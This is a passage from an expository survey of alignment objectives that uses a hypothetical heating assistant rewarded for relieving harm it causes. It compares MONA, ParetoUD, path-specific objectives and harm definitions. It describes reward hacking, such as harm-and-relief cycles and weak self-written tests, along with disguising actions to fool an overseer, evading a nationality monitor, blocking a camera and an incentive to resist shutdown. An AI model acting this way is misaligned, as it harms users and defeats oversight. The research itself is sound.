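Suppose the assistant switches off Ana's boiler by mistake at the start of a four-hour evening, and it loses 1 point for each point of comfort she loses. If the baseline is the starting state or inaction from the start, the assistant loses 10 points for every hour she stays cold, so restarting the boiler after one hour saves it 30 points. If the baseline is inaction from the present step, it loses all 40 points when it switches the boiler off, and restarting saves it nothing. It will then leave her cold for the evening if it loses even 1 point by restarting the boiler.

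The score in the first table does give the assistant 10 points for reheating, because it counts gains as well as losses. This credit gives the assistant a reason to repair its mistakes, but the assistant can also exploit it through the harm-and-relief cycle. A developer who measures from the present step can safely keep the credit only if the score first deducts points for the full harm.

Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting desirable when the agent undoes something that was only a means to the task, such as opening a door, but not when it undoes a consequence of the task, such as the rescue of the vase. They found that every baseline proposed by then either removed all reason for offsetting or permitted both kinds, and they called for a new one.

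The 2020 paper had suggested a solution. The designer uses inaction from the start as the baseline and rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that the agent loses reward by undoing its work. For Ana, that means rewarding the agent for each warm hour, which is the same as the comfort reward. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to overlook the harm that comes with the completed task. Many tasks have no moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

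Lindner and colleagues propose a baseline that uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. Under this baseline, the agent could not interfere with the effects of achieving its goal, but it could undo everything else. If the goal is to restart a failed boiler, Ana's warmth is one of those effects, so the assistant could not take it away again. It could still close a window it had opened to clear the fumes. The proposal needs a correct graph and a definite goal, and Lindner and colleagues leave other tasks as an open problem.

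Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares its whole plan with doing nothing from the start of that period. The agent would have a reason to close the door behind it, but no reason to reverse changes it made long ago that people may now rely on. They acknowledge that bad offsetting can still occur within the period and that delayed harm can fall outside it.

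The boundary between two periods would need particular care if the developer also gave credit for improvements. Suppose each period is a day, and the assistant switches off Ana's heating for the last hour. It loses 10 points that day. The next morning, the baseline is that the house stays cold for 24 hours, a loss of 240 points. If the assistant heats the house first thing and switches the heating off again for the last hour, it scores 230 points, and it can repeat this every day for the rest of the winter.

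### Two definitions of harm

The scores so far let a gain in one hour cancel a loss in another. Many people think that an agent shouldn't trade harm for benefit so freely, and two groups of researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to give it separate weight. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common view in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Suppose that an agent takes action a in circumstances x, with outcome y. The harm, compared with a default action ā, is

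h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

where U is the person's utility and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. In words, it is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting cases in which they would have been worse off as zero. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities exchanged.

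Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. Four in five patients survive under either treatment, so an agent that maximises survival is indifferent between them. But half of the patients whom the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0.

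Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds the default's by the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any harm in return for a slightly larger benefit. They propose maximising U − λh instead, so that each unit of harm needs more than 1 + λ units of benefit to justify it. In the notation of the heating example, a is 1 and b is 1 + λ. With those weights, the agent cannot gain from a cycle of harm and relief, provided that the calculation includes the harm.

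Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, d, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. On their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome's utility to the person is below d.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse. The default depends on what the person is entitled to expect. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a normal part of a waiter's income, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

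Both definitions can be applied to an hour of cold followed by complete relief. The default action is to leave the thermostat alone, and the default utility is the utility of a warm house.

| What the developer evaluates | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cycle, by Ana's comfort at the end | no harm | no harm |
| The whole cycle, by her total comfort over both hours | harm of 10 | harm |
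| The reheating alone, compared with doing nothing | benefit of 10 | no harm |

Neither definition specifies which row to use. Beckers and colleagues deliberately combine everything that matters about an outcome into a single variable, and if that variable is the temperature at the end of the evening, it doesn't record the cold hour. They also mention using separate variables for separate times, to distinguish a death now from one a moment later. Richens and colleagues concentrate on single actions with single outcomes and leave sequences as an extension. For a harm that ends in full relief, the developer has to define the outcome as the whole history, and the two definitions then agree.

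The formula above and the causal test from Beckers and colleagues can disagree when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose a power cut would have stopped the boiler just as the assistant switched it off. Ana would have been equally cold without the assistant, so the formula gives a harm of 0. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the power cut did not cool the house, since the boiler was already off, and ask what would have happened if the assistant had left the boiler alone. The house would have stayed warm, so on their test the assistant caused the cold and harmed Ana. Richens and colleagues have a more general formula, restricted to chosen causal paths, that can give the same result, but Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom. The causal test seems right for deciding whom to blame, but the simpler formula loses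 little as an incentive here, because Ana is no worse off than she would have been without the assistant.

A default utility has an advantage over a default action when the assistant has to send a command every hour. Beckers and colleagues allow an omission to be a cause, and Ana is entitled to a warm house, so an assistant that skips a command harms her. A default action of doing nothing would miss this harm, although Richens and colleagues could choose a better default, such as the old thermostat's schedule. Beckers and colleagues also object that, under a definition based on a default action, an agent can never do harm by taking that action. A doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction has harmed the patient, but this would not count as harm if following the guidelines were the default.

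Richens and colleagues reply that some harmless actions count as harmful under the causal definition, and that the definition is too hard to compute for models such as one they use to choose doses of an antipsychotic drug. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is intractable in general but expect the cases that matter in practice to involve only a few variables, as the case of Ana's house does.

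An agent that stays with a person long enough may be able to change either default. If the developer set the default utility by Ana's recent experience, then once she had got used to cold spells, the next one would no longer fall below the default. A default action copied from the assistant's usual behaviour would fail in the same way. The developer can prevent this by taking the default from before the assistant arrived, when Ana set the thermostat herself.

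## Objectives meant to remove the gain from influencing the person

A developer can fix the standard for measuring harm by taking the default from before the assistant arrived. The developer can also fix which version of the person applies that standard, and Carroll and colleagues compare several objectives that do this. Real-time reward fails for Ana because she scores the harm while she is warm and the relief while she is cold. Potential-based shaping can't correct this because it never changes which policy is best. Most side-effect penalties measure changes in the surroundings rather than in the person.

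We can compare the alternatives using the scores that warm and cold Ana gave earlier. We also assume that reheating a cold house burns extra fuel, which takes 1 point off the score whether she is warm or cold. Doing nothing still scores 0.

| What the assistant does | Warm Ana's score | Cold Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| switches off the heating in a warm house | −4 | −10 |
| reheats a cold house | 3 | 9 |
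| One complete cycle | −1 | −1 |

Real-time reward adds warm Ana's −4 for losing the heat to cold Ana's 9 for regaining it, so the assistant gains 5 points a cycle. If the same Ana scores both steps, the assistant loses 1 point. Warm Ana gives little weight to the cold, but she places the same low value on losing the heat as on regaining it, so by her scoring the relief never outweighs the harm.

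### One evaluator for every step

Initial reward scores the whole sequence by the person's cognitive state at the start, θ₀:

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + … + R_θ₀(step H−1).

Ana is warm when the assistant arrives, so each cycle loses 1 point. Developers come close to this design when they learn a reward model once and train a system against it over many steps. The reward model has to cover the harm as well as the relief. If the developer asked warm Ana only about offers of heat, and scored switching the heat off at 0 for lack of data, each cycle would earn 3 points.

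An objective that always judges outcomes by the preferences a person had when the developer learned them also preserves any mistakes in those preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the best policy under this objective keeps him one. If he recovers his original outlook, the system converts him again, although by then he objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because if the system has kept him in the same state, he will still express the preferences of that state.

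Initial reward gives a system no credit for changing preferences, but optimizing it can still change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each step of it at −10. Initial reward counts only the ambitious Derek's scores, so the best policy under it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The change in his preferences is a side effect, because Derek can't live the life he first wanted without coming to dislike it. The best policy would be the same even if his later scores were far below −10.

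A system can instead replan at every step, using the person's current preferences to evaluate the whole plan. Such a system leaves Bob alone if he recovers by chance, and it stops pushing Derek once he dislikes poetry. But if Derek's ambition then returned, the system would push him again, and he could keep entering and leaving the profession indefinitely.

Natural-shifts reward allows for changes that would have happened anyway. It scores each step by the states the person might have been in under the inaction policy, weighted by their probabilities:

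Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction policy) × R_θ(step t).

With a working thermostat, Ana would have stayed warm, so warm Ana scores every step and the cycle again loses 1 point. If the boiler fails by itself, she would have been cold, so cold Ana scores every step from then on. She gives 9 points for a rescue and −10 + 9 = −1 for any cycle the assistant adds afterwards. The assistant therefore earns more for real help than under initial reward, where warm Ana gives the same rescue only 3 points.

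This objective doesn't help Derek. Without the system he would have kept his ambition, so the objective still scores outcomes by his ambitious preferences. It also lets the system serve clickbait indefinitely. A reader who had never been shown any would still trust the recommendations, and the objective scores every item by that reader's preferences, so the real reader's disillusionment never lowers the score. Carroll and colleagues add that using this objective means giving up on helping people reach better preferences than they would have developed by themselves.

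Under privileged reward, the developer picks one cognitive state, θ*, and uses it to score everything. Warm Ana and an Ana who knows everything the assistant has done are both sensible choices, and either would block the cycle. But the developer can't tell from the scores which state to choose. Since Bob's case and Diana's have identical numbers, Carroll and colleagues infer that no single formula could favor both the original Bob and the energetic Diana. Choosing the ambitious Derek would lead to the same unhappy poet as before.

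### Whether feeling cold changes the evaluator

These three objectives block the heating cycle only if the developer's model treats warm Ana and cold Ana as different evaluators. Carroll and colleagues leave that choice open, though they doubt that a passing bodily state should count as a change of evaluator. If the developer shares their doubt and records Ana's chill as part of the state of the world, the model contains only one Ana, who scores switching off the heating at −4 when she is warm and reheating at 9 when she is cold. Initial, natural-shifts and privileged reward would each use her scores and give the assistant 5 points a cycle, as real-time reward does.

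The same choice creates a dilemma for constrained real-time reward. This objective maximises real-time reward, but it allows only policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | inaction policy).

This objective requires the person's cognitive states to develop exactly as they would have without the system. If feeling cold counts as a cognitive state, the assistant must not make Ana cold. But it also must not warm her when the boiler fails on its own, because she would have stayed cold without the assistant. If feeling cold doesn't count, the assistant is allowed to make her cold and then warm her, and cycling earns 5 points. Even in Carroll and colleagues' own examples, inaction is usually the only optimal policy under this objective.

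The developer can avoid the dilemma by scoring hours instead of changes, as the comfort reward does. If Ana scores every cold hour below every warm one on a common scale, the cycle loses points whether the model contains one Ana or two. The choice of evaluator gives real protection when the developer has only scores for separate actions, as with most feedback.

### Requiring every version of the person to agree

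All the objectives so far can lead to policies that some version of the person likes less than having no system at all. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a test that they call unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the total that a person in state θ would expect to give policy π. The policy passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction policy) for every reachable θ,

where a state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. In Ana's house, the cycle scores −1 by both versions of her and inaction scores 0, so the cycle fails. Restarting a failed boiler scores 3 by warm Ana and 9 by cold Ana, so it passes.

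Under this test alone, the assistant could do harm as long as it also gave enough real help to outweigh it. Suppose it restarts a failed boiler and then runs two cycles. Warm Ana gives the whole sequence 3 − 2 = 1 and cold Ana gives it 9 − 2 = 7. Both totals are above 0, so the sequence passes. Carroll and colleagues add a second requirement, Pareto efficiency, and call the combined rule ParetoUD. The second requirement rules out a policy if another policy that passes the test scores at least as high with every version of the person and higher with at least one. Both versions of Ana score restarting the boiler higher without the cycles, so the assistant has to stop after the restart.

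The rule permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to take up either career. Taylor's undecided self, cook self and teacher self all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either choice. But Bob's original self objects to even one conspiracy theory and the tired Diana objects to every nudge, so only inaction passes in both cases, and Diana's trainer would never speak to her. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings because inaction always satisfies it. That reason isn't strictly correct, since inaction always passes the first test but can fail the second, as it does for Taylor. Their practical worry is still reasonable, because people's possible selves often disagree.

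The disagreement would get worse as systems became more persuasive, because each new way of influencing a person can add another version of them whose objection blocks an action. Suppose an assistant could convince Ana that any use of heating is shameful. That version of her would be reachable and would object to restarting the boiler, so the rule would forbid restarting it even if the assistant never tried to persuade her.

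More surprisingly, the rule can allow an agent to create a painful want. In the earlier example, Charlie drinks two units of water a day instead of one after an AI system makes him anxious about dehydration. The original Charlie scores two units at 0 and one unit at −1, so he favours the influence. The anxious Charlie also prefers two units to one, because two is closer to his new target of three. Yet his daily score is now −5, and it would have been −1 without the influence. His anxiety doesn't count against the influence because the anxious Charlie would be anxious with either amount of water. Carroll and colleagues list making him anxious as an optimal policy under ParetoUD and mark it as hard to assess.

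All of these objectives require a developer to know how people in different cognitive states would score the same events, and most also require a model of how people move between states. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning both from a large and varied group of people, which assumes that people in the same state score events alike and change in the same ways. This may be feasible for a heating assistant, because the developer could interview people in warm and cold rooms, but it would be much harder when the states involve ambitions or political beliefs.

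### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

A developer who can't model Ana's possible selves could simply shorten the assistant's horizon to one hour. As noted earlier, this stops the two-hour cycle but also stops the assistant from warming the house before Ana gets home. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the short horizon and get the useful planning back. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, a MONA agent picks the action that maximises

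r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will improve future prospects. The agent receives no credit for anything that happens after the current step.

Heating the empty house an hour before Ana comes home earns no request reward, r_I, but an overseer who expects her to be glad of it might add 8 points. Switching off the heating while she is at home also earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who expects her to get cold subtracts 10 points. The assistant therefore learns to heat the house before she arrives and to leave the heating on while she is there.

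The more important case is when the overseer misses the problem. Suppose the assistant disguises the switch-off as a routine boiler test, and the overseer gives it 0. Under ordinary training with the same rewards, the assistant earns 0 for the test and 10 for fulfilling the request that follows, so it learns to run unnecessary tests. Under MONA it still earns 10 for fulfilling the request, but that reward isn't credited to the earlier test. Even though the overseer is fooled, running the test scores 0, the same as doing nothing, and any small penalty would make it score worse.

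Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. An ordinary agent has this incentive over its present rewards and over later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has it only over its present rewards, which include the overseer's approval. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now.

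The researchers tested the method in three settings, giving the ordinary and MONA agents the same rewards in each. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better code. The ordinary model's strategy resembles the first half of a harm-and-relief cycle, because its first step creates the situation in which it later earns reward, though nobody suffers in between. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they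 think this affected what it learned.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model given ordinary training evaded the monitor by describing the same finances more harshly for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each form, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

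The third was a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but the agent can obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both in. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, and the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, an agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do so without learning to obstruct the camera.

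The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with an automatic estimate. A frozen copy of the model finished each episode, and its result became the approval for the first step. The agent then learned to hint at nationality in a way the frozen copy detected. In Ana's house, a developer might estimate approval by simulating the next few hours and counting fulfilled requests. Switching off the heating would then earn 10 points immediately, so the cycle would return even with a horizon of one hour. The overseer must judge whether a plan seems good for Ana, rather than forecast how much credit it will bring.

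The length of a step also matters. If the assistant submits a heating schedule for the whole evening as one action, it can put the cold spell and the reheating in the same step, and the only protection MONA gives is the overseer's judgment of the schedule. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. They accept that the agent will perform worse, because it can't learn good long-term strategies that no overseer would understand. They considered the risks from the systems of early 2025 limited, so they didn't recommend MONA for them. MONA also doesn't stop a model from pursuing a plan for reasons that didn't come from this training.

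### Removing the path through the person

MONA shortens the horizon for everything the agent does. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) instead removes the incentive to use one chosen part of the world, which it calls delicate state, such as a person's preferences. In the paper's simplest case, a person is standing on a short path. The agent can take a longer path for a small reward, or push the person into a river and then take the short one. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person. A path-specific agent evaluates its plans as though the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the longer path. It can still respond to the world as it finds it, so if the person is already in the river, it takes the short path.

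A simple version of the objective is

E[Σ r(s_t, a_t, z⁰_t)],

where z⁰_t is the person's state as it would have been without the agent's influence, used in place of the state the agent brings about. Carroll and colleagues class this approach with natural-shifts reward for the same reason.

When the assistant switches off Ana's heating, she gets uncomfortably cold and asks for heat, and meeting her request earns the assistant 10 points. If the developer treats her bodily state as delicate and holds it at warm in the calculation, she has no discomfort and makes no request, so the assistant gains nothing by switching the heating off. After a real boiler failure she would have been cold anyway, so heating the house still earns the full 10 points.

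But this also removes the assistant's reason to protect her. Suppose an hour without heating saves fuel worth 1 point and reduces Ana's comfort by 10 points. An ordinary comfort reward would count both, for a total of −9. With her bodily state held at warm, the objective counts only the fuel, so the assistant switches the heating off. Ana is just as cold, even though the assistant isn't using her discomfort as a means. Carroll and colleagues point out that this kind of design assumes that accidental effects on people are milder than deliberate ones, and that the simulated recommender in the 2022 paper seems to violate this assumption. The developer of a heating assistant can easily fix the problem by penalising a low room temperature directly, since that penalty doesn't depend on how Ana feels. It is harder to find a substitute for preferences that an outsider can measure.

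### Reward learning that the agent cannot steer

Some agents are still learning what to value while they act. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. Such an agent may steer the learning towards a function that is easier to satisfy, or refuse to learn at all. They define two properties that would prevent steering:

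- A learning process is unriggable if the reward function the agent can expect to learn, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whatever it does. Otherwise the process is riggable.
- It is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its reward function only by learning facts about its environment. Otherwise it is influenceable.

The second property can be written

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

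where h is the agent's history of actions and observations, μ is a possible environment and R is a reward function. The history can change which environment the agent believes it is in, but the environment alone determines which reward function is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and that the reverse also holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

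Suppose the assistant will heat Ana's house once tonight, and it first asks her how much the heat is worth. She answers 4 points if she is warm and 10 if she is cold. By using 1 point of fuel to chill the room before it asks, the assistant can raise its score from 4 to 10 − 1 = 9. But if heat is really worth 4, chilling the room reduces what it achieves from 4 to 3, and if heat is really worth 10, from 10 to 9. Chilling the room is worse under either value, and the assistant does it only because it can choose which value is used to score it. Armstrong and colleagues warn of this kind of decision, which is inferior under every relevant reward function.

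A developer could make the process uninfluenceable by taking the value of heat from how Ana set her thermostat last winter, which the assistant can discover but can't alter. Choosing between 4 and 10 by coin toss would make the process unriggable but not uninfluenceable. The average would be 7 whatever the assistant did, but the toss wouldn't reveal any fact about Ana.

Neither property blocks the harm-and-relief cycle. The original request reward has both, because the developer wrote it in advance and nothing the assistant does can change it, yet it still gives the assistant 10 points for every cycle. The properties stop an agent from choosing a convenient standard, but Ana's assistant doesn't need to choose one, because the standard it has already rewards the harm. They also don't remove the reason to make Ana cold once to find out how much she minds, since that test does uncover a fact.

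### Standards for a role and limits on influence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for replacing preferences as the target with normative standards suited to an AI system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and says the people affected should negotiate those standards. People already expect human professionals to meet the standards of their role. A heating engineer who disabled boilers to repair them would be acting wrongly even if the customers were grateful for the repairs.

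Whether such standards exclude the cycle depends on how the developer writes them. A rule against switching off the heating to earn credit for restoring it forbids only that method. An assistant that is still rewarded per request could obey the rule and make the house cold another way, by opening a window or failing to order fuel. A duty to keep the house at 20 degrees while Ana is at home covers every method, including ones nobody has thought of, because the assistant fails whenever the house is colder than that. The developer must also build this duty into the training signal. If the developer checks only whether the assistant handled each request properly, the assistant can pass every check and still gain from causing more requests.

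*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* would measure a system by its counterfactual contribution to people's lasting ability to flourish. A cycle that leaves Ana where she would have been anyway contributes nothing by that measure, so no special rule is needed to exclude it. Under the theory, gains elsewhere also cannot compensate for a loss that crosses a critical threshold. But the theory deliberately offers concepts and procedures instead of equations, so a developer would still have to decide what to measure and how often, since comparing only the start and end of a winter would miss the cold hours in between.

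Kanwal and Tran come closer to a formal objective. In their proposal, which they call constructive alignment, a system maximises an estimate of the person's true well-being while it respects several constraints on how it may change that person. One of them limits total influence:

Σ_t d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]) ≤ B.

Here π₀ is a baseline policy, d measures the distance between two average preference states, and B is a budget. Another limit applies to each step. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For example, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor.

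If the estimate of well-being is right, the cycle scores badly even without the constraints. They matter when the estimate is wrong, for example because it counts requests. Let feeling warm be 0 and feeling cold be 1, and suppose B is 20 for the winter. The assistant can then run 20 one-hour cycles before the budget runs out, so the constraint limits the harm but doesn't remove the incentive. It would also stop a genuine rescue after 20 hours, because each hour that Ana is warm when she would otherwise have been cold uses one point. And because the formula compares averages, an assistant that tossed a coin to decide whether to persuade Ana to want 18 degrees or 22 would leave her average preference at 20 and use none of the budget.

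Two of the other constraints suit her case better. Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back at the end. If Ana knew what the assistant had done, she would presumably prefer a winter of steady warmth to the one she had. Epistemic integrity forbids a system from worsening factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. An assistant that lets Ana believe her boiler is faulty breaks this constraint, and if it tells her the truth, she can judge the winter properly. Together the two constraints rule out a hidden cycle, though neither is defined in terms of heating, relief or harm.

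They would not exclude every cycle. If Ana had been told about each cold spell and had grown used to them, she might endorse the winter in retrospect. Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances, the distance measure and the baseline for others to settle, and do not present the proposal as a complete solution. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, because it would then protect those damaged preferences.

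The table compares the designs. The entries for designs that choose an evaluator apply if the developer treats warm and cold Ana as separate evaluators and has her scores for each action. "Welcome influence" includes Diana's nudges and the persuasion that helps Taylor choose a career.

| Design | Blocks the heating cycle | Permits welcome influence | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Yes | Only if the person favours it at the start | The person's scores at the start, for harm as well as relief |
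| Natural-shifts reward | Yes | Only if the person would have favoured it anyway | How the person would have changed without the system, and the scores at each stage |
| Constrained real-time reward | Yes, but also forbids genuine rescues | No | How the person would have changed, and how each policy changes them |
| Privileged reward | Yes, with either Ana | If the chosen version favours it | Which version of the person should decide |
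| ParetoUD | Yes | Only if no reachable version prefers inaction | Every reachable version's scores |
| One-hour horizon | Yes | Only if it pays at once | The number of steps from harm to credit |
| MONA | Yes, if approval doesn't count future requests and each step is short | If the overseer approves | An overseer's forecast of what each action will do for the person |
| Path-specific objective | Removes the gain, but allows the same harm for other reasons | Only as a side effect | Which states are delicate, and their values without influence |
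| Uninfluenceable reward learning | No | If the learned reward function favours it | A fact about the person that the agent can't alter |
| Standards for the system's role | If they cover results and reach the training signal | If the role includes it, as a trainer's does | Agreed standards and a way to check them |
| Constructive alignment | If the person learns the truth and would object | Within the budget | A baseline, tolerances, and estimates of preferences and beliefs |
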